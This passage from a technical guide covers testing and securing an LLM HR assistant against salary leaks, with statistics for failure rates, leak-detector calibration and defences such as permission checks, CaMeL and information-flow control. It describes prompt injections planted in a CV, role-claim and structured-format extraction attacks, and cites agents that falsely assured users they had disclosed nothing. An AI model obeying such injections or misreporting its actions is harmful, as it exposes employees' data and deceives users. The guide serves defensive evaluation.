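This gives 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 versions of the assistant with a rule. Without a rule, the first two factors don't apply, so there are 4 versions. The withheld condition can use the plain rule, placed before the records, which also gives 4 versions.

The fixed set has 100 forbidden and 50 permitted single-turn requests, and the team sends each twice with fresh data. The withheld condition needs only the forbidden ones. After this stage, the team picks one version for 40 scripted conversations of five turns each and for the adaptive attacker:

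| Part of the test | Versions | Calls per version | Total calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | 16 | 300 | 4,800 |
| No rule | 4 | 300 | 1,200 |
| Salary withheld | 4 | 200 | 800 |
| Scripted conversations | 1 | 200 | 200 |
| Adaptive attacker, with and without the filter | 2 | up to 1,500 | up to 3,000 |
| All | | | up to 10,000 |

Here a call means one user message and its reply. An assistant with tools may query the model several times before it replies, so the bill could be higher.

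Every forbidden request sent with a rule in place counts toward the comparison for all four factors. For example, 8 of the 16 versions have the plain rule and 8 have the detailed one, which gives 1,600 forbidden requests for each rule. The plan can also show whether the detailed rule helps only when reasoning is off, which a team would not find out by varying one factor at a time.

Each further factor with two settings doubles the number of versions with a rule. Testing all seven candidates this way would take 128 versions and 38,400 calls for that part alone. The team can leave some factors at the values it plans to use, or test a balanced selection of the combinations, but then it cannot separate some of the factors' joint effects.

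### Fixing the plan before the first call

Pre-registration means writing a dated plan before seeing any results. The plan should define the main outcome, such as the share of forbidden requests in the "rule" condition for which the reply gives the colleague's salary to within 1,000. The team should also specify which leak detector it will use, how it will treat missing responses and when the test will end.

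Without a stopping rule, a team can keep testing until it gets a good result. Suppose the assistant discloses a salary in 2% of responses and the team tests it in batches of 100. A batch has a 13% chance of containing no disclosures (0.98¹⁰⁰). If the team stops at the first clean batch, it has a 76% chance of getting one within ten batches and reporting that the assistant passed its latest test.

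Choosing between wordings creates the same problem. If a team tests ten equally weak rules on 100 requests each, there is also a 76% chance that at least one will show no failures. After choosing a version from the factorial plan, the team should measure its failure rate on requests it didn't use to make the choice.

The plan should also allow the test to be stopped early for safety reasons, for example if a tool in the test copy reaches a real system.

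### What to record

For each planned trial, the test harness should store:

- the trial's number, condition, requester and correct answer;
- the exact model identifier, the provider, the time and all settings;
- the full context, including the invented salaries and canaries;
- the raw response, before any filter or parser changes it;
- the name and arguments of every tool call;
- every error and retry.

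A label such as "latest" does not reliably identify a model, because the provider can attach it to a new one. Serpa and colleagues removed 19 such labels from their list of models, and they warn that even a versioned identifier may later point to a different version. Models can also become unavailable during a study. Fairoze and colleagues had to leave two Grok models out of their later experiments because xAI had retired the identifiers.

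A team that keeps the raw responses can correct a scoring mistake without repeating the test. The scoring in *Adaptive Adversaries* doesn't count protected values inside a "refusal window", a stretch of output treated as part of a refusal. In one scenario, this rule can miss a real disclosure of an employee's email address, so the benchmark also provides a count that includes those outputs.

The team should check tool arguments directly rather than rely on the assistant's summary of its actions. Shahriar and colleagues found that in 34.5% of the sessions in which agents revealed a private fact, the agent assured the user in its final response that it had disclosed nothing personal.

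### Missing responses

Some trials will produce no usable result. Dong and colleagues recovered tool arguments from 109 of their 120 responses, including 23 of 24 by Claude Sonnet 4.6 but only 14 of 24 by Claude Haiku 4.5. The disclosure rate depends on how one treats the other 11:

| Model | Missing counted as safe | Missing dropped | Missing counted as disclosures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 21% | 36% | 63% |
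| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 75% | 78% | 79% |
| All five models | 50% | 55% | 59% |

The result for Sonnet barely changes, but Haiku's rate could be almost anywhere from 21% to 63%. The comparison between sessions with and without a rule is also uncertain. If several of Haiku's ten missing responses came from its six sessions without a rule, the lack of disclosures in those sessions means little.

Dropping missing responses leaves the measured disclosure rate accurate only if they would have contained disclosures as often as the others. Suppose the staff assistant gives 1,000 responses, of which 100 disclose a salary, so the true rate is 10%. If it writes 500 of its refusals as plain text that the parser cannot read, dropping them raises the measured rate to 20% (100 of 500). If instead the parser fails on 60 of the disclosures because they list many salaries and exceed the length limit, the measured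 rate falls to 4.3% (40 of 940).

Evertz and colleagues excluded about 10% of trials in their main experiment because of tool errors, reasonably wanting to avoid counting technical failures as resistance to attack. But if attacks made tool errors more likely, excluding those trials would overstate how often attacks succeed in practice.

For each condition, the team should report how many trials it assigned and how many it could parse. It should also report the lowest and highest possible disclosure rates, counting every missing response first as a non-disclosure and then as a disclosure. Reading the raw text can resolve many of these cases. A malformed tool call may still contain a salary, and whether it counts as a disclosure depends on what the real application would do with the call.

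Repeating a trial until the response parses biases the results towards whatever the model writes in the correct format. Retries are appropriate when a technical problem prevented a response. Serpa and colleagues retried after 10, 30 and 60 seconds when a provider limited their rate of requests, and logged other service failures as errors. If the provider's safety system blocks a reply, the team should record the block as a result, since it may also happen to real users.

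### Testing again after a change

The company should repeat the fixed requests after any change to the model, the system prompt, the search or the tools. It should also repeat them on a schedule, in case the provider has changed the model without changing its identifier.

The company should test the old and new versions side by side while both are available, in random order and with fresh invented data. If the provider has already retired the old model, the company can compare the new results only with its stored ones, and differences in the service or the test harness may affect the comparison.

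Successful attacks from the adaptive test belong in the fixed set for later versions, as a separate group. They show whether a known weakness has returned, but counting them in the main rate would distort it, because they were chosen for their success. The adaptive attacker also has to start again after each change, because a new rule may fail against attacks written to get around it.

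## Scoring the responses and calculating the failure rate

The test plan for the staff assistant produces up to 10,000 saved responses. To calculate the failure rate, the team has to decide which responses disclose a salary, allow for mistakes in those decisions, and estimate how far the measured rate could be from the true one.

### What each leak detector misses

Suppose Ana's invented salary is 61,000. Each detector finds some disclosures of it and misses others:

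| Detector | Finds | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | "61,000" | "61k", "sixty-one thousand" |
| Match after normalising and decoding | Other number formats and common encodings | "About 5,083 a month" and encodings nobody listed |
| Text overlap or embedding similarity | Long passages copied with small changes | A single figure in an otherwise ordinary reply |
| Model judge given the protected data | Many paraphrases, hints and approximations | Anything it misreads, and statistical traces |
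| Decoder trained on the tested model | Traces spread over many replies | Secrets unlike those it trained on |
| Human reading | Most disclosures that a reply expresses in words | Unfamiliar languages and encodings, and statistical traces |

Normalising puts text into a standard form before the search, for example by removing currency signs and turning number words into digits. It works only for the variations the testers expected. A search for a salary also raises more false alarms than a search for a canary, because unrelated figures can match a salary by chance.

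An embedding is a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text, so that similar texts have similar lists. Comparing embeddings works better for detecting a copied system prompt than a leaked salary, because "Ana earns 61,000" and "Ana earns 52,000" have similar embeddings even though only the correct figure is a disclosure. Srivastav and colleagues consider both text matching and embeddings unreliable for telling a safe summary from a paraphrased leak. When they replaced the judge's scores with embedding similarity while training Qwen-2.5-14B, the trained model leaked in 18.0% of company cases instead of 6.3%.

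A model judge is a second language model that reads the response and decides whether it leaks protected data. The judge needs that data, because otherwise it cannot distinguish Ana's salary from a figure the assistant made up. Sahu and colleagues gave their judge the confidential instructions, the attack message and the reply. The judge had to count fragments, paraphrases and encoded versions as leaks.

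Unlike the other scoring methods, a trained decoder estimates what an attacker could infer from many replies, as in the experiments on inadvertent leakage. The team should therefore report its result separately from the share of responses that disclose a salary.

Any leak detector has to read the whole reply. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) studied models guarding a password and measured risk as the probability that a reply's first token reveals it. They then sampled 8,064 longer replies from a model with 4 billion parameters. The model leaked the password in 388 of them. In 170 of those (44%), the leak came only after the first token, so a detector that checked only that token would have missed them.

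### Checking a judge against people

Srivastav and colleagues checked their judge, GPT-4.1-Nano, on 30 responses. Three people with experience in machine-learning security labeled each response without seeing the judge's verdict or knowing which system wrote it. They mostly agreed about leaks, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.82, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The judge matched the majority's verdict on 29 of the 30 responses (97%). A different judge, GPT-5.1, picked the better of two responses and agreed with people on 80% of 30 pairs.

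With only 30 responses, the 95% confidence interval for the judge's agreement on leaks runs from 83% to almost 100%. Agreement is also a poor measure of a detector when leaks are rare. If 2.4% of the staff assistant's responses disclose a salary, a detector that never flags anything will agree with a perfect reader 97.6% of the time. The team therefore needs to measure sensitivity and specificity separately.

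In another field, *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to judge whether pairs taken from different reviews of a scientific paper were similar. On 164 labeled pairs, the judge correctly identified 61 of the 70 similar pairs (87%) and 91 of the 94 dissimilar pairs (97%).

The choice of judge can noticeably change the measured leak rate. Srivastav and colleagues rescored Qwen-2.5-14B's company answers with Mistral-Small-4, a judge from a different developer. The leak rate rose from 46.5% to 51.2% for the model with only a policy prompt, but fell from 6.3% to 4.5% for the version trained to limit detail. A judge that catches more leaks and raises fewer false alarms would produce both changes. Therefore, a team can't correct for a judge's errors by adding or subtracting a fixed number of points.

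### Correcting for detector errors

If θ is the true share of responses that leak, the detector flags some of those leaks and, by mistake, some of the clean responses. The share it flags, q, is

q = sensitivity × θ + (1 − specificity) × (1 − θ)

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) rearranges this equation to find the true share:

θ = (q + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

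This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which dates from 1978.

Suppose the detector flags 80 of 2,000 responses to forbidden requests, so q is 4.0%. It caught 85% of the planted leaks and passed 98% of the clean responses in the earlier check with a stub model. The estimate is then

(0.04 + 0.98 − 1) / (0.85 + 0.98 − 1) = 0.02 / 0.83 ≈ 2.4%

With about 48 leaks among the 2,000 responses, the detector would catch about 41 and wrongly flag about 39 of the 1,952 clean responses, which accounts for the 80 flags.

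The correction raises high rates. If the detector flags 60% of responses when there is no rule, the corrected estimate is 70%, because missed leaks outnumber false alarms. Very low rates can produce a negative estimate. For example, 30 flags in 2,000 responses would give −0.6%, because false alarms alone should produce about 40. The team should report a negative estimate as zero, with an upper limit.

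The 85% and 98% are estimates from 200 planted leaks and 500 clean responses. If they were exact and all 2,000 responses were independent, the 95% interval for the failure rate would be 1.4% to 3.4%. Allowing for the uncertainty in both estimates widens the interval to 0.6% to 4.2%.

Most of the interval's extra width comes from uncertainty in the specificity, because nearly all the responses are clean. Scoring 2,000 clean examples instead of 500 would narrow the interval to 1.1–3.7%, whereas doubling the live test would narrow it only to 0.8–4.0%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) proposes a way to divide the labeled examples between the two types to minimize the interval's width.

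*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when the denominator is small, as it is for a very weak detector. The text-reading judge in the user-memory experiment by Fairoze and colleagues detected 8.2% of the facts present and wrongly reported 2.4% of those absent, so the denominator would be 0.058. An error of one percentage point in q would then change the estimate by 17 points.

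#### When the calibration does not fit

The correction is valid only if the detector makes errors on real responses as often as it did on the labeled ones. If most real leaks are paraphrases, its sensitivity may be closer to 53% than to 85%, as in the earlier breakdown by type of leak. The failure rate estimated from the same 80 flags would then be about 4.0%.

The estimate depends just as much on the clean examples. When the testers left Ana's salary out of the invented results for the live test, the detector still reported it for 1% of requests. That suggests a specificity of 99% on the model's actual replies, which would raise the estimate from 2.4% to 3.6%. The scripted examples may have produced more false alarms because the testers deliberately made them difficult.

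Experiments with attack detectors show that a calibration can transfer badly to new material. *The Model's Tell* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) detected requests that try to extract hidden text, using the probabilities that the target model assigns to certain tokens. Each detector's score is the chance that it rates a random attack above a random harmless request, so guessing would score 0.5. On Llama-3.1-8B, a version that used the last 20 tokens of the input scored 0.954 on familiar attacks but 0.611 on new ones. Another version measured how likely the model was to continue by announcing that it was about to disclose its prompt, and its score fell only from 0.989 to 0.977. Testers therefore have to check whether a detector still works on new material.

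The same problem arises when a team uses one set of error rates for several models or rules. A stricter rule might prevent open disclosures but not paraphrased ones, which would lower the detector's sensitivity and make the rule look better than it is.

The team can remove much of this uncertainty by having people read some of the test's responses. If they read all 80 flagged responses and confirm 41 leaks, the team no longer needs the specificity and can divide 41 by the sensitivity of 85%, which again gives about 48 leaks, or 2.4%. They can then check the sensitivity by reading a random sample of the unflagged responses.

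### How far the rate could be from the truth

Even with a perfect detector, another set of requests would give a different count. For x failures in n independent trials, the measured rate is p = x/n, and the Wilson interval is

[p + z²/2n ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence. Six failures in 300 responses give a rate of 2% and an interval from 0.9% to 4.3%. The simpler formula in many textbooks, p ± 1.96√(p(1 − p)/n), can produce limits below zero when failures are rare.

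The exact interval, also called Clopper–Pearson, uses the binomial probabilities directly and is usually a little wider. For 10 failures in 10,000 trials, it runs from 0.048% to 0.18%. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) use this case in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* to show that even 10,000 samples give an imprecise estimate of a rare failure's rate, although their paper misprints the upper limit.

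#### When no response fails

A test with no failures still has an upper limit. If each response fails with probability p, the chance that n independent responses are all clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

With 0 failures in 300 trials, the upper bound on the failure rate is 1%. To show that the rate is below 0.1%, the team needs about 3,000 trials without a failure. In n trials, one failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n, and two raise it to about 6.3/n.

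A system with a true failure rate below 0.1% can easily fail a test that requires 3,000 trials without a failure. If the true rate is 0.05%, the chance of passing is only 22%. At 0.01%, it is 74%. A team that needs to demonstrate a rate below 0.1% should therefore plan a larger test, unless it expects the true rate to be far lower.

Pooling results across models can mislead. None of the 160 direct requests by Fairoze and colleagues produced the code, which gives an upper bound of 1.9% on the average failure rate of the eight models. The bound for any one model is 14%, because each received only 20 requests. If one model failed 14% of the time and the other seven never failed, the average would still be below 1.9%.

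Even the 14% bound requires 20 independent trials, but the requests used only five wordings. If a model always responds the same way to a given wording, the check amounts to five trials and the bound rises to 45%.

### Repeated responses to the same prompt

The amount of information in repeated responses depends on their correlation, ρ. It is 0 if knowing that a prompt failed once says nothing about its other responses, and 1 if a prompt either always fails or never does. With m responses to each prompt,

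effective number of trials = total responses / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Suppose the team sends 300 prompts ten times each and the correlation between responses to the same prompt is 0.5. The 3,000 responses are then equivalent to 3,000 / 5.5 ≈ 545 independent ones. If none of the 3,000 fails, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 0.55%, rather than the 0.1% it would be if all the responses were independent. But the team can't estimate the correlation from a test without failures, so a cautious team would count the 300 prompts as 300 trials and report a bound of 1%.

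Angell and colleagues found that prompts can differ greatly in risk. They estimated that one harmful request to Llama-3.1-8B had about a 1 in 7 million chance of producing a harmful reply. The riskiest of 25 ordinary rewordings raised the chance to 0.14%, about 10,000 times as high.

Repeating a request can still reveal failures. The same model's most likely reply was harmful for 1.6% of 313 requests, but 74.0% of the 313 produced at least one harmful reply in 10,000 samples. These experiments measured compliance with harmful requests, so they don't provide a value of ρ for salaries, but they suggest that ρ lies between the two extremes.

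Similar prompts may also fail together, for example forty requests that differ only in the name they contain. The messages in one attacker's session may fail together too, so the 30 runs of the adaptive attacker count as 30 trials, even if they contain 1,500 messages.

A cluster bootstrap calculates an interval that allows for such groups. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* randomly drew 82 papers from its set of 82, allowing repeats, and recalculated the corrected rate from all the pairs in those papers. Each time, it also varied the judge's sensitivity and specificity to reflect their uncertainty. The interval was the middle 95% of the results from 10,000 repetitions.

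The staff assistant's testers can do the same with whole prompts, or with whole templates if several prompts share one. If no response failed, every draw will contain no failures and the interval will wrongly run from zero to zero, so the team needs the 3/n bound instead.

### Whether the rule made a difference

To measure the effect of the rule, the team compares responses to the same requests with and without it. Suppose the model is already cautious about pay, and the team sends 400 requests once under each condition:

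| | Disclosed with the rule | Not disclosed with the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosed without the rule | 10 | 14 |
| Not disclosed without the rule | 2 | 374 |

The failure rate is 6% without the rule (24 of 400) and 3% with it (12 of 400). The difference depends only on the 16 requests with different outcomes. The rule prevented 14 disclosures and 2 appeared only with it, so the difference is 12 / 400, or 3 percentage points. Its 95% interval is

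0.03 ± 1.96 × √(14 + 2 − (14 − 2)²/400) / 400

which runs from 1.1 to 4.9 points. If the team ignored the pairing and treated the conditions as two unrelated samples, the interval would be 0.1 to 5.9 points, and it would be much less clear that the rule helped.

If each request has several responses, the team should calculate the share of that request's responses that disclose confidential data under each condition, then subtract one share from the other. The team should calculate the interval from the variation in these differences across requests.

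### Forecasting failures too rare to observe

A test of 1,000 requests may contain none of the failures that would occur in 100,000. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to predict such failures by extrapolating from the probability that each request would produce one. These probabilities give some information even if every reply in the test was harmless.

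For the staff assistant, the method would work like this:

1. Draw 1,000 forbidden requests of the kind that users will send.
2. Estimate p, the probability that the assistant discloses a salary, for each request. This usually takes many replies per request, although testers can calculate the probability of a specific reply directly if they have access to the model's token probabilities.
3. Convert each p to a score, −ln(−ln p).
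4. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line between each score and the logarithm of the share of requests that score at least as high.
5. Extend the line to 1 request in 100,000.

On this line, every tenfold increase in rarity divides −ln p by the same number. Suppose the line puts the riskiest 1 in 100 requests at a disclosure probability of at least 0.1% and the riskiest 1 in 1,000 at 1% or more. Then −ln p falls from 6.9 to 4.6, a division by 1.5. Two more divisions by 1.5 give the forecast:

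| Riskiest requests | Disclosure probability of at least | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.1% | Test |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1% | Test |
| 1 in 10,000 | 4.6% | Forecast |
| 1 in 100,000 | 13% | Forecast |

Jones and colleagues tested the method on Claude models from 2024, mainly with requests for instructions about dangerous substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast the worst of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true probability 86% of the time. Across all their tests of this kind, 72% of the forecasts were that close, and 34% of all the forecasts were too low. The tests assumed that later use would involve the same kinds of requests as the evaluation and that attackers would not adapt.

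Later results are mixed. Angell and colleagues randomly split 7,725 reworded harmful requests into groups of 30% and 70%, and estimates from the smaller group predicted the highest risks in the larger group well. This was an easy test of extrapolation, because the larger group was only slightly more than twice the size of the smaller one and contained rewordings of the same questions.

Schwarzer and Niekum used real user prompts labeled toxic in a chatbot dataset, and forecast the highest probability that a response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. In one example, which they chose because the error was large, it was too low by a factor of about 60, even though the test prompts and the later prompts came from randomly splitting one set.

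Forecasts can be too low when the test happens to miss a rare kind of request. In the password experiment, specially optimised attacks made up 0.32% of the prompts. A test with 44 prompts usually contained none of them, while a later set of 891 usually contained at least one. The line fitted to the ordinary prompts could not predict how the model would respond to these attacks. The researchers greatly reduced this error by training the model to have a more predictable pattern of risk, but a company that buys a commercial service usually can't train the model this way.

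#### Making rare failures more common

Importance sampling is an alternative to extrapolation. Angell and colleagues altered a model's internal vectors so that it gave harmful replies more often, then counted each harmful reply with the weight

P(reply | original model) / P(reply | altered model)

If the altered model is 100 times as likely as the original to give a reply, that reply counts as one hundredth of a failure. The method's estimates matched those from ordinary sampling, and it needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. But altering the model requires access to its parameters, and the estimate applies only to the request tested.

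*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) describes a method for estimating rare events without such access and applies it to 12 models, including two frontier ones. It measured excessive use of computing resources, so the method may not work equally well for disclosures.

Estimates of very small probabilities need to be checked against cases where the true probability is known. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) found that one method overestimated probabilities most for the rarest events. Other methods searched for inputs that would trigger the event, often found none, and returned an estimate of zero, which a team might mistake for evidence that the model is safe.

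### Reading the result of an attack campaign

An attack campaign searches for failures instead of sampling them, so its success rate has to be interpreted differently. If an attacking program obtains a salary in 5 of 30 runs, its observed success rate is 17%, with a 95% interval from 7% to 34%. The program's true success rate is a lower bound on the assistant's vulnerability, in the sense that the best possible attacker with the same access could use the same program and would succeed at least as often.

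The failure rate measured with optimised attacks is not a lower bound on how often ordinary use leads to a disclosure. Jones and colleagues point out that optimisation can find failures too rare to occur in practice. The search can also miss common failures if it covers the wrong kinds of input or stops before finding the most effective attack.

If all 30 runs fail, the 95% upper bound on the success rate is 9.5%. This bound applies only to new runs of the same program with the same message limit against the same version of the assistant. It does not apply to other attackers, because the 30 runs are not a random sample of everything an attacker might try. If 3,000 runs all failed, the bound would fall to 0.1%, but it still would not apply to other attackers.

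In the study by Sahu and colleagues, direct requests never extracted the secrets, but requests for structured formats often did. Even a very low statistical bound on the failure rate for direct requests would not have shown how often the other attacks succeed.

Srivastav and colleagues tried two prompt injections on each of their trained models, using 100 requests from a user with the role of intern. The trained Qwen model leaked nothing, which gives an upper bound of 3% on its leak rate for each injection. Under three other attacks, in which the user claimed or implied a higher role, it leaked in up to 8 of 100 cases. Llama and Gemma models with the same training leaked more under the injections, so a result of zero leaks for a training method may apply only to the model tested.

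### A specimen results statement

With invented results, the report on the staff assistant could read:

> The team tested one dated version of the model in a copy of the staff assistant with no tools. The detailed rule came before the records, reasoning was on, and the context held all 40 invented salaries in every trial. The team sent 1,000 forbidden requests twice each, none of which it had used to choose the rule, and all 2,000 trials produced a readable response. The detector flagged 80 responses, and two readers confirmed that 41 disclosed the requested salary to within 1,000. Because the detector caught 85% of planted leaks, the estimated failure rate is 2.4% of responses (95% interval 1.5% to 3.3%, allowing for a correlation of 0.5 between responses to the same request). The readers found no disclosures in a random sample of 300 unflagged responses. Without the rule, the estimated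 failure rate on the same requests was 69.9%, a paired difference of 67.5 percentage points (62 to 73). The assistant wrongly refused 15 of 500 permitted requests, or 3.0% (1.8% to 4.9%). An adaptive attacking program, which knew the rule but none of the salaries, obtained a colleague's salary in 5 of 30 runs of up to 50 messages, or 17% (7% to 34%). Other attackers may succeed more often. The test did not measure what someone could infer from many replies that do not state a salary. The results apply only to this version of the model, the prompt and the application.

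## Choosing where to enforce the rule

If the staff assistant discloses a salary in 2.4% of its responses to forbidden requests, the company can reword the rule and test again. It can also enforce the rule outside the prompt: before the records reach the context, when the model calls a tool, as data moves between tools, in the model's weights, or after the model writes its reply.

### Before the records reach the context

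The application can leave the model out of the decision about which records to fetch:

1. The engineer signs in, and the application takes his identity from the sign-in system.
2. The model turns his question into a request for data.
3. The application runs the query under the engineer's identity, and the database returns only the rows he may see.
4. The application puts those rows in the context, and the model writes the reply.

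Ana's salary never enters the engineer's context, which satisfies non-interference for her record. This protects her salary from any prompt he writes and from trained decoders.

*Beyond Document Retrieval* (2026) divides the permission check into three parts: whether the user may access the person or thing in the question, whether the user's role covers that area of the business, and which fields to mask. An engineer might be allowed to see Ana's job title but not her salary. The paper recommends running these checks outside the model and before the query runs. If a name is ambiguous, the checks should also run before the assistant offers a choice of matches. Otherwise, when an engineer asks about Ana's disciplinary record, the assistant might ask which of two Anas he means and so reveal that both have disciplinary records.

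*Privacy Conductor* (2026) puts the check in a gate that never reads the text of the request, so a persuasive message can't influence it. The gate uses the requester's role and relationships, which could include being someone's line manager. An accountable authority writes the policy.

*Protection Is Not One Event* (2026), a survey of defences for systems that retrieve documents, concludes that late permission checks are far riskier than early ones. It cites a test by Budigi and Sirigiri in which row-level permissions inside the database reduced leakage between customers from 0.2% to zero across 1,000 queries. That count is weak evidence on its own, because zero leaks in 1,000 queries is compatible with a true rate of 0.3%. The better reason to trust a database check is that an auditor can read it and confirm that every query passes through it.

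The main drawback is having to keep permissions up to date for every source the assistant searches. A payroll database already has them, but an archive of old emails may not. Vector databases, which store embeddings of documents so that software can search by meaning, are a particular risk. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that early releases of several had no authentication, and that most of a text can be reconstructed from its embedding. An indexed copy of the payroll therefore needs the same protection as the original.

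The assistant also loses some abilities. If the engineer asks for the sales team's total pay, the assistant can't calculate it from records it never receives, so the developer has to provide a separate query that returns only the totals the company allows.

#### How early checks still fail

A permission check enforces whatever the permission list contains, including mistakes. *Protection Is Not One Event* reports that one group of retrieval defences remained vulnerable when 5% to 10% of the permission labels on documents were wrong. Filters that predict what is confidential can miss confidential material even when the labels are right. In another study the paper covers, such filters caught only 74% of what they should have when users left out the project's name.

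Caches and memories can let data bypass the check because they store text the model wrote for someone else. If the application saves a note about Ana's pay from an HR manager's conversation, the note needs the same permissions as her salary record. A simple precaution is to keep a separate cache and memory for each user, though this means repeating some work.

Permitted records can also reveal forbidden ones. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) warns that models can infer sensitive facts from harmless fragments or by combining documents. The two team averages that revealed Ana's salary would always pass a permission check. The company has to prevent such inferences in the policy, for example by publishing averages once a year for fixed groups.

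### When the model calls a tool

The proxy that reduced forbidden tool choices to zero in Uppala's experiment sits between an agent and its tools. Each tool has tags such as "payments" or "analytics", and each agent has a signed token with its role. When the agent requests the list of tools, the proxy returns only those whose tags match the role. It checks the role again at every call, because the model might invent the name of a hidden tool or get it from planted text.

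In 1,000 requests on a single machine, the proxy took a median of 1.5 milliseconds to return the list, and 99% of requests took less than 4.5 milliseconds. A model typically takes half a second to 30 seconds to respond, so users would not notice the delay, although a busy network would add to it. The proxy also shortens the prompt, because a written list of permissions for 500 tools would add about 25,000 tokens to each request.

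The proxy never blocked a permitted call, but it changed how often models succeeded at permitted tasks. Compared with a written rule, it raised Llama's success rate from 78% to 82% and lowered Qwen's from 61% to 49%. Claude Haiku 4.5 stayed at about 19%. Uppala attributes the differences to the shorter list of tools. When no permitted tool could satisfy a request, Qwen called no tool 86% of the time, up from 35%, so the shorter list may have made it less likely to call tools in general.

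For the staff assistant, per-tool permissions are too coarse. Every employee may look up their own salary, so the proxy has to let the engineer's assistant call the salary tool, and the model could then use it to request Ana's record. Unless the user is an HR manager, the tool should take the employee's identity from the sign-in system and ignore any name the model supplies.

The token must also describe the right party. Uppala's proxy checks the agent's role, so an assistant that serves the whole company under one HR role would pass every check, which is the confused deputy problem again. Uppala's guarantee also doesn't cover a stolen signing key, malicious tool descriptions, or an agent that passes its task to another agent with broader permissions.

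### Separating untrusted text from privileged actions

Permission checks on the requester do not stop an instruction planted in a job applicant's CV, because the HR manager who opens the CV is allowed to see every salary. David C at the National Cyber Security Centre passes on the principle that when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. While the assistant reads the CV, it should have only the applicant's access, which includes no salaries.

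Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, describe six ways to build agents on a similar principle. Once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any harmful action. The patterns differ in how much freedom the model keeps:

| Pattern | How it works | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | It can do only what is on the list |
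| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before reading any outside text | Planted text can still change what goes into an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns, for example, only yes or no | Planted text can make that answer wrong |
| Dual model | One model uses tools, and another reads untrusted text without tools | The untrusted text can still corrupt the second model's output |
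| Code, then execute | The model writes a program that calls tools and other models | As for a fixed plan |
| Context minimisation | The application removes the user's message before the model writes the reply | The message still determines which data the application fetches |

Most of these patterns do not protect against the user, because an engineer who types the attack himself is instructing the model that makes the plan. The action-selector and context-minimisation patterns can help, but only if the actions themselves check his permissions.

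#### CaMeL

CaMeL, which researchers at Google and ETH Zurich introduced in 2025, combines several of these ideas. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes a privileged model that reads only the user's request and writes a plan, and a quarantined model that processes untrusted data and has no tools. A custom interpreter runs the plan, tracks where each piece of data came from, and checks a policy before every tool call.

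When the HR manager asks for a reply to the applicant, the plan might contain three steps: read the CV, have the quarantined model draft a letter, and send it. Instructions in the CV can distort the letter, but they can't add a salary search, because the interpreter runs only the steps in the plan. This protection disappears if the developer has already put the 40 salaries in the quarantined model's context.

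CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants instructions in the material agents work with. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) calls the loss of usefulness comparatively modest.

#### Tracking who may read the data

Information-flow control attaches a label to each piece of data and carries the label along as programs use it. A label can list the people who may read the data. When an agent combines two records, only people on both lists may read the result:

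readers(combined) = readers(record 1) ∩ readers(record 2)

If Ana and HR may read Ana's record, and Ben and HR may read Ben's, only HR may read text based on both records. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) uses a policy that lets a tool send data out only if every recipient may read it. The software would therefore block a letter to the applicant that drew on Ana's record, whatever instructions the CV contained.

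*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a system of this kind built at Microsoft. FIDES stopped every attack in AgentDojo when it had suitable policies, but without the policy checks, practical attacks remained possible against all the designs compared in the paper, including FIDES. This suggests that the checks provided the protection and that hiding some data from the model was not enough.

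With policy checks off, FIDES completed 6.3% fewer tasks than a basic agent because hiding data made tasks harder. When policies were enforced, it completed 8% more tasks than the basic agent with GPT-4o and 16% more with o1 (both 2024 models). An agent that reads everything soon picks up restrictive labels and loses permission to act, whereas FIDES hides some data from the model until it is needed.

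Newer results make it harder to judge what such systems add. In *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026), every model tested under CaMeL and a newer design resisted all 105 AgentDojo attacks, even with policy enforcement turned off. A perfect score on this benchmark therefore no longer shows that a policy works. It is also weak evidence that a system would resist attackers who adapt to its defenses.

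#### What tracking costs

A model's reply can depend on anything in its context, so a cautious system gives the reply the most restrictive label on anything the model has read. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls the result label explosion, in which each piece of data accumulates so many labels that tracking them becomes pointless. For the staff assistant, even a sales budget total would carry the restrictions of every salary included in it.

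The developer then needs a trusted step that releases some results, such as a program that outputs only the total. The guarantee depends on this step being correct. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) uses a checker to classify each proposed release as safe or blocked. The paper reports very low leakage but acknowledges that a mistake by the checker could disclose private data.

*SPA* (2026), which covers agents that keep information between queries, points out a similar weakness in systems with a separate policy for each tool. These policies can express more than simple labels, but the system is secure only if every policy is correct and complete. *APPA* (2026) lets developers add labels gradually, which makes adoption easier for a company whose older tools have no labels.

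FIDES and CaMeL assume that the user is trustworthy. To protect Ana's salary from the engineer, the application would have to treat its own reply as data sent to him. If all 40 records were in the context, it would have to block every answer, even one about holidays. Filtering the records before retrieval avoids this problem.

### Training the model on roles and permissions

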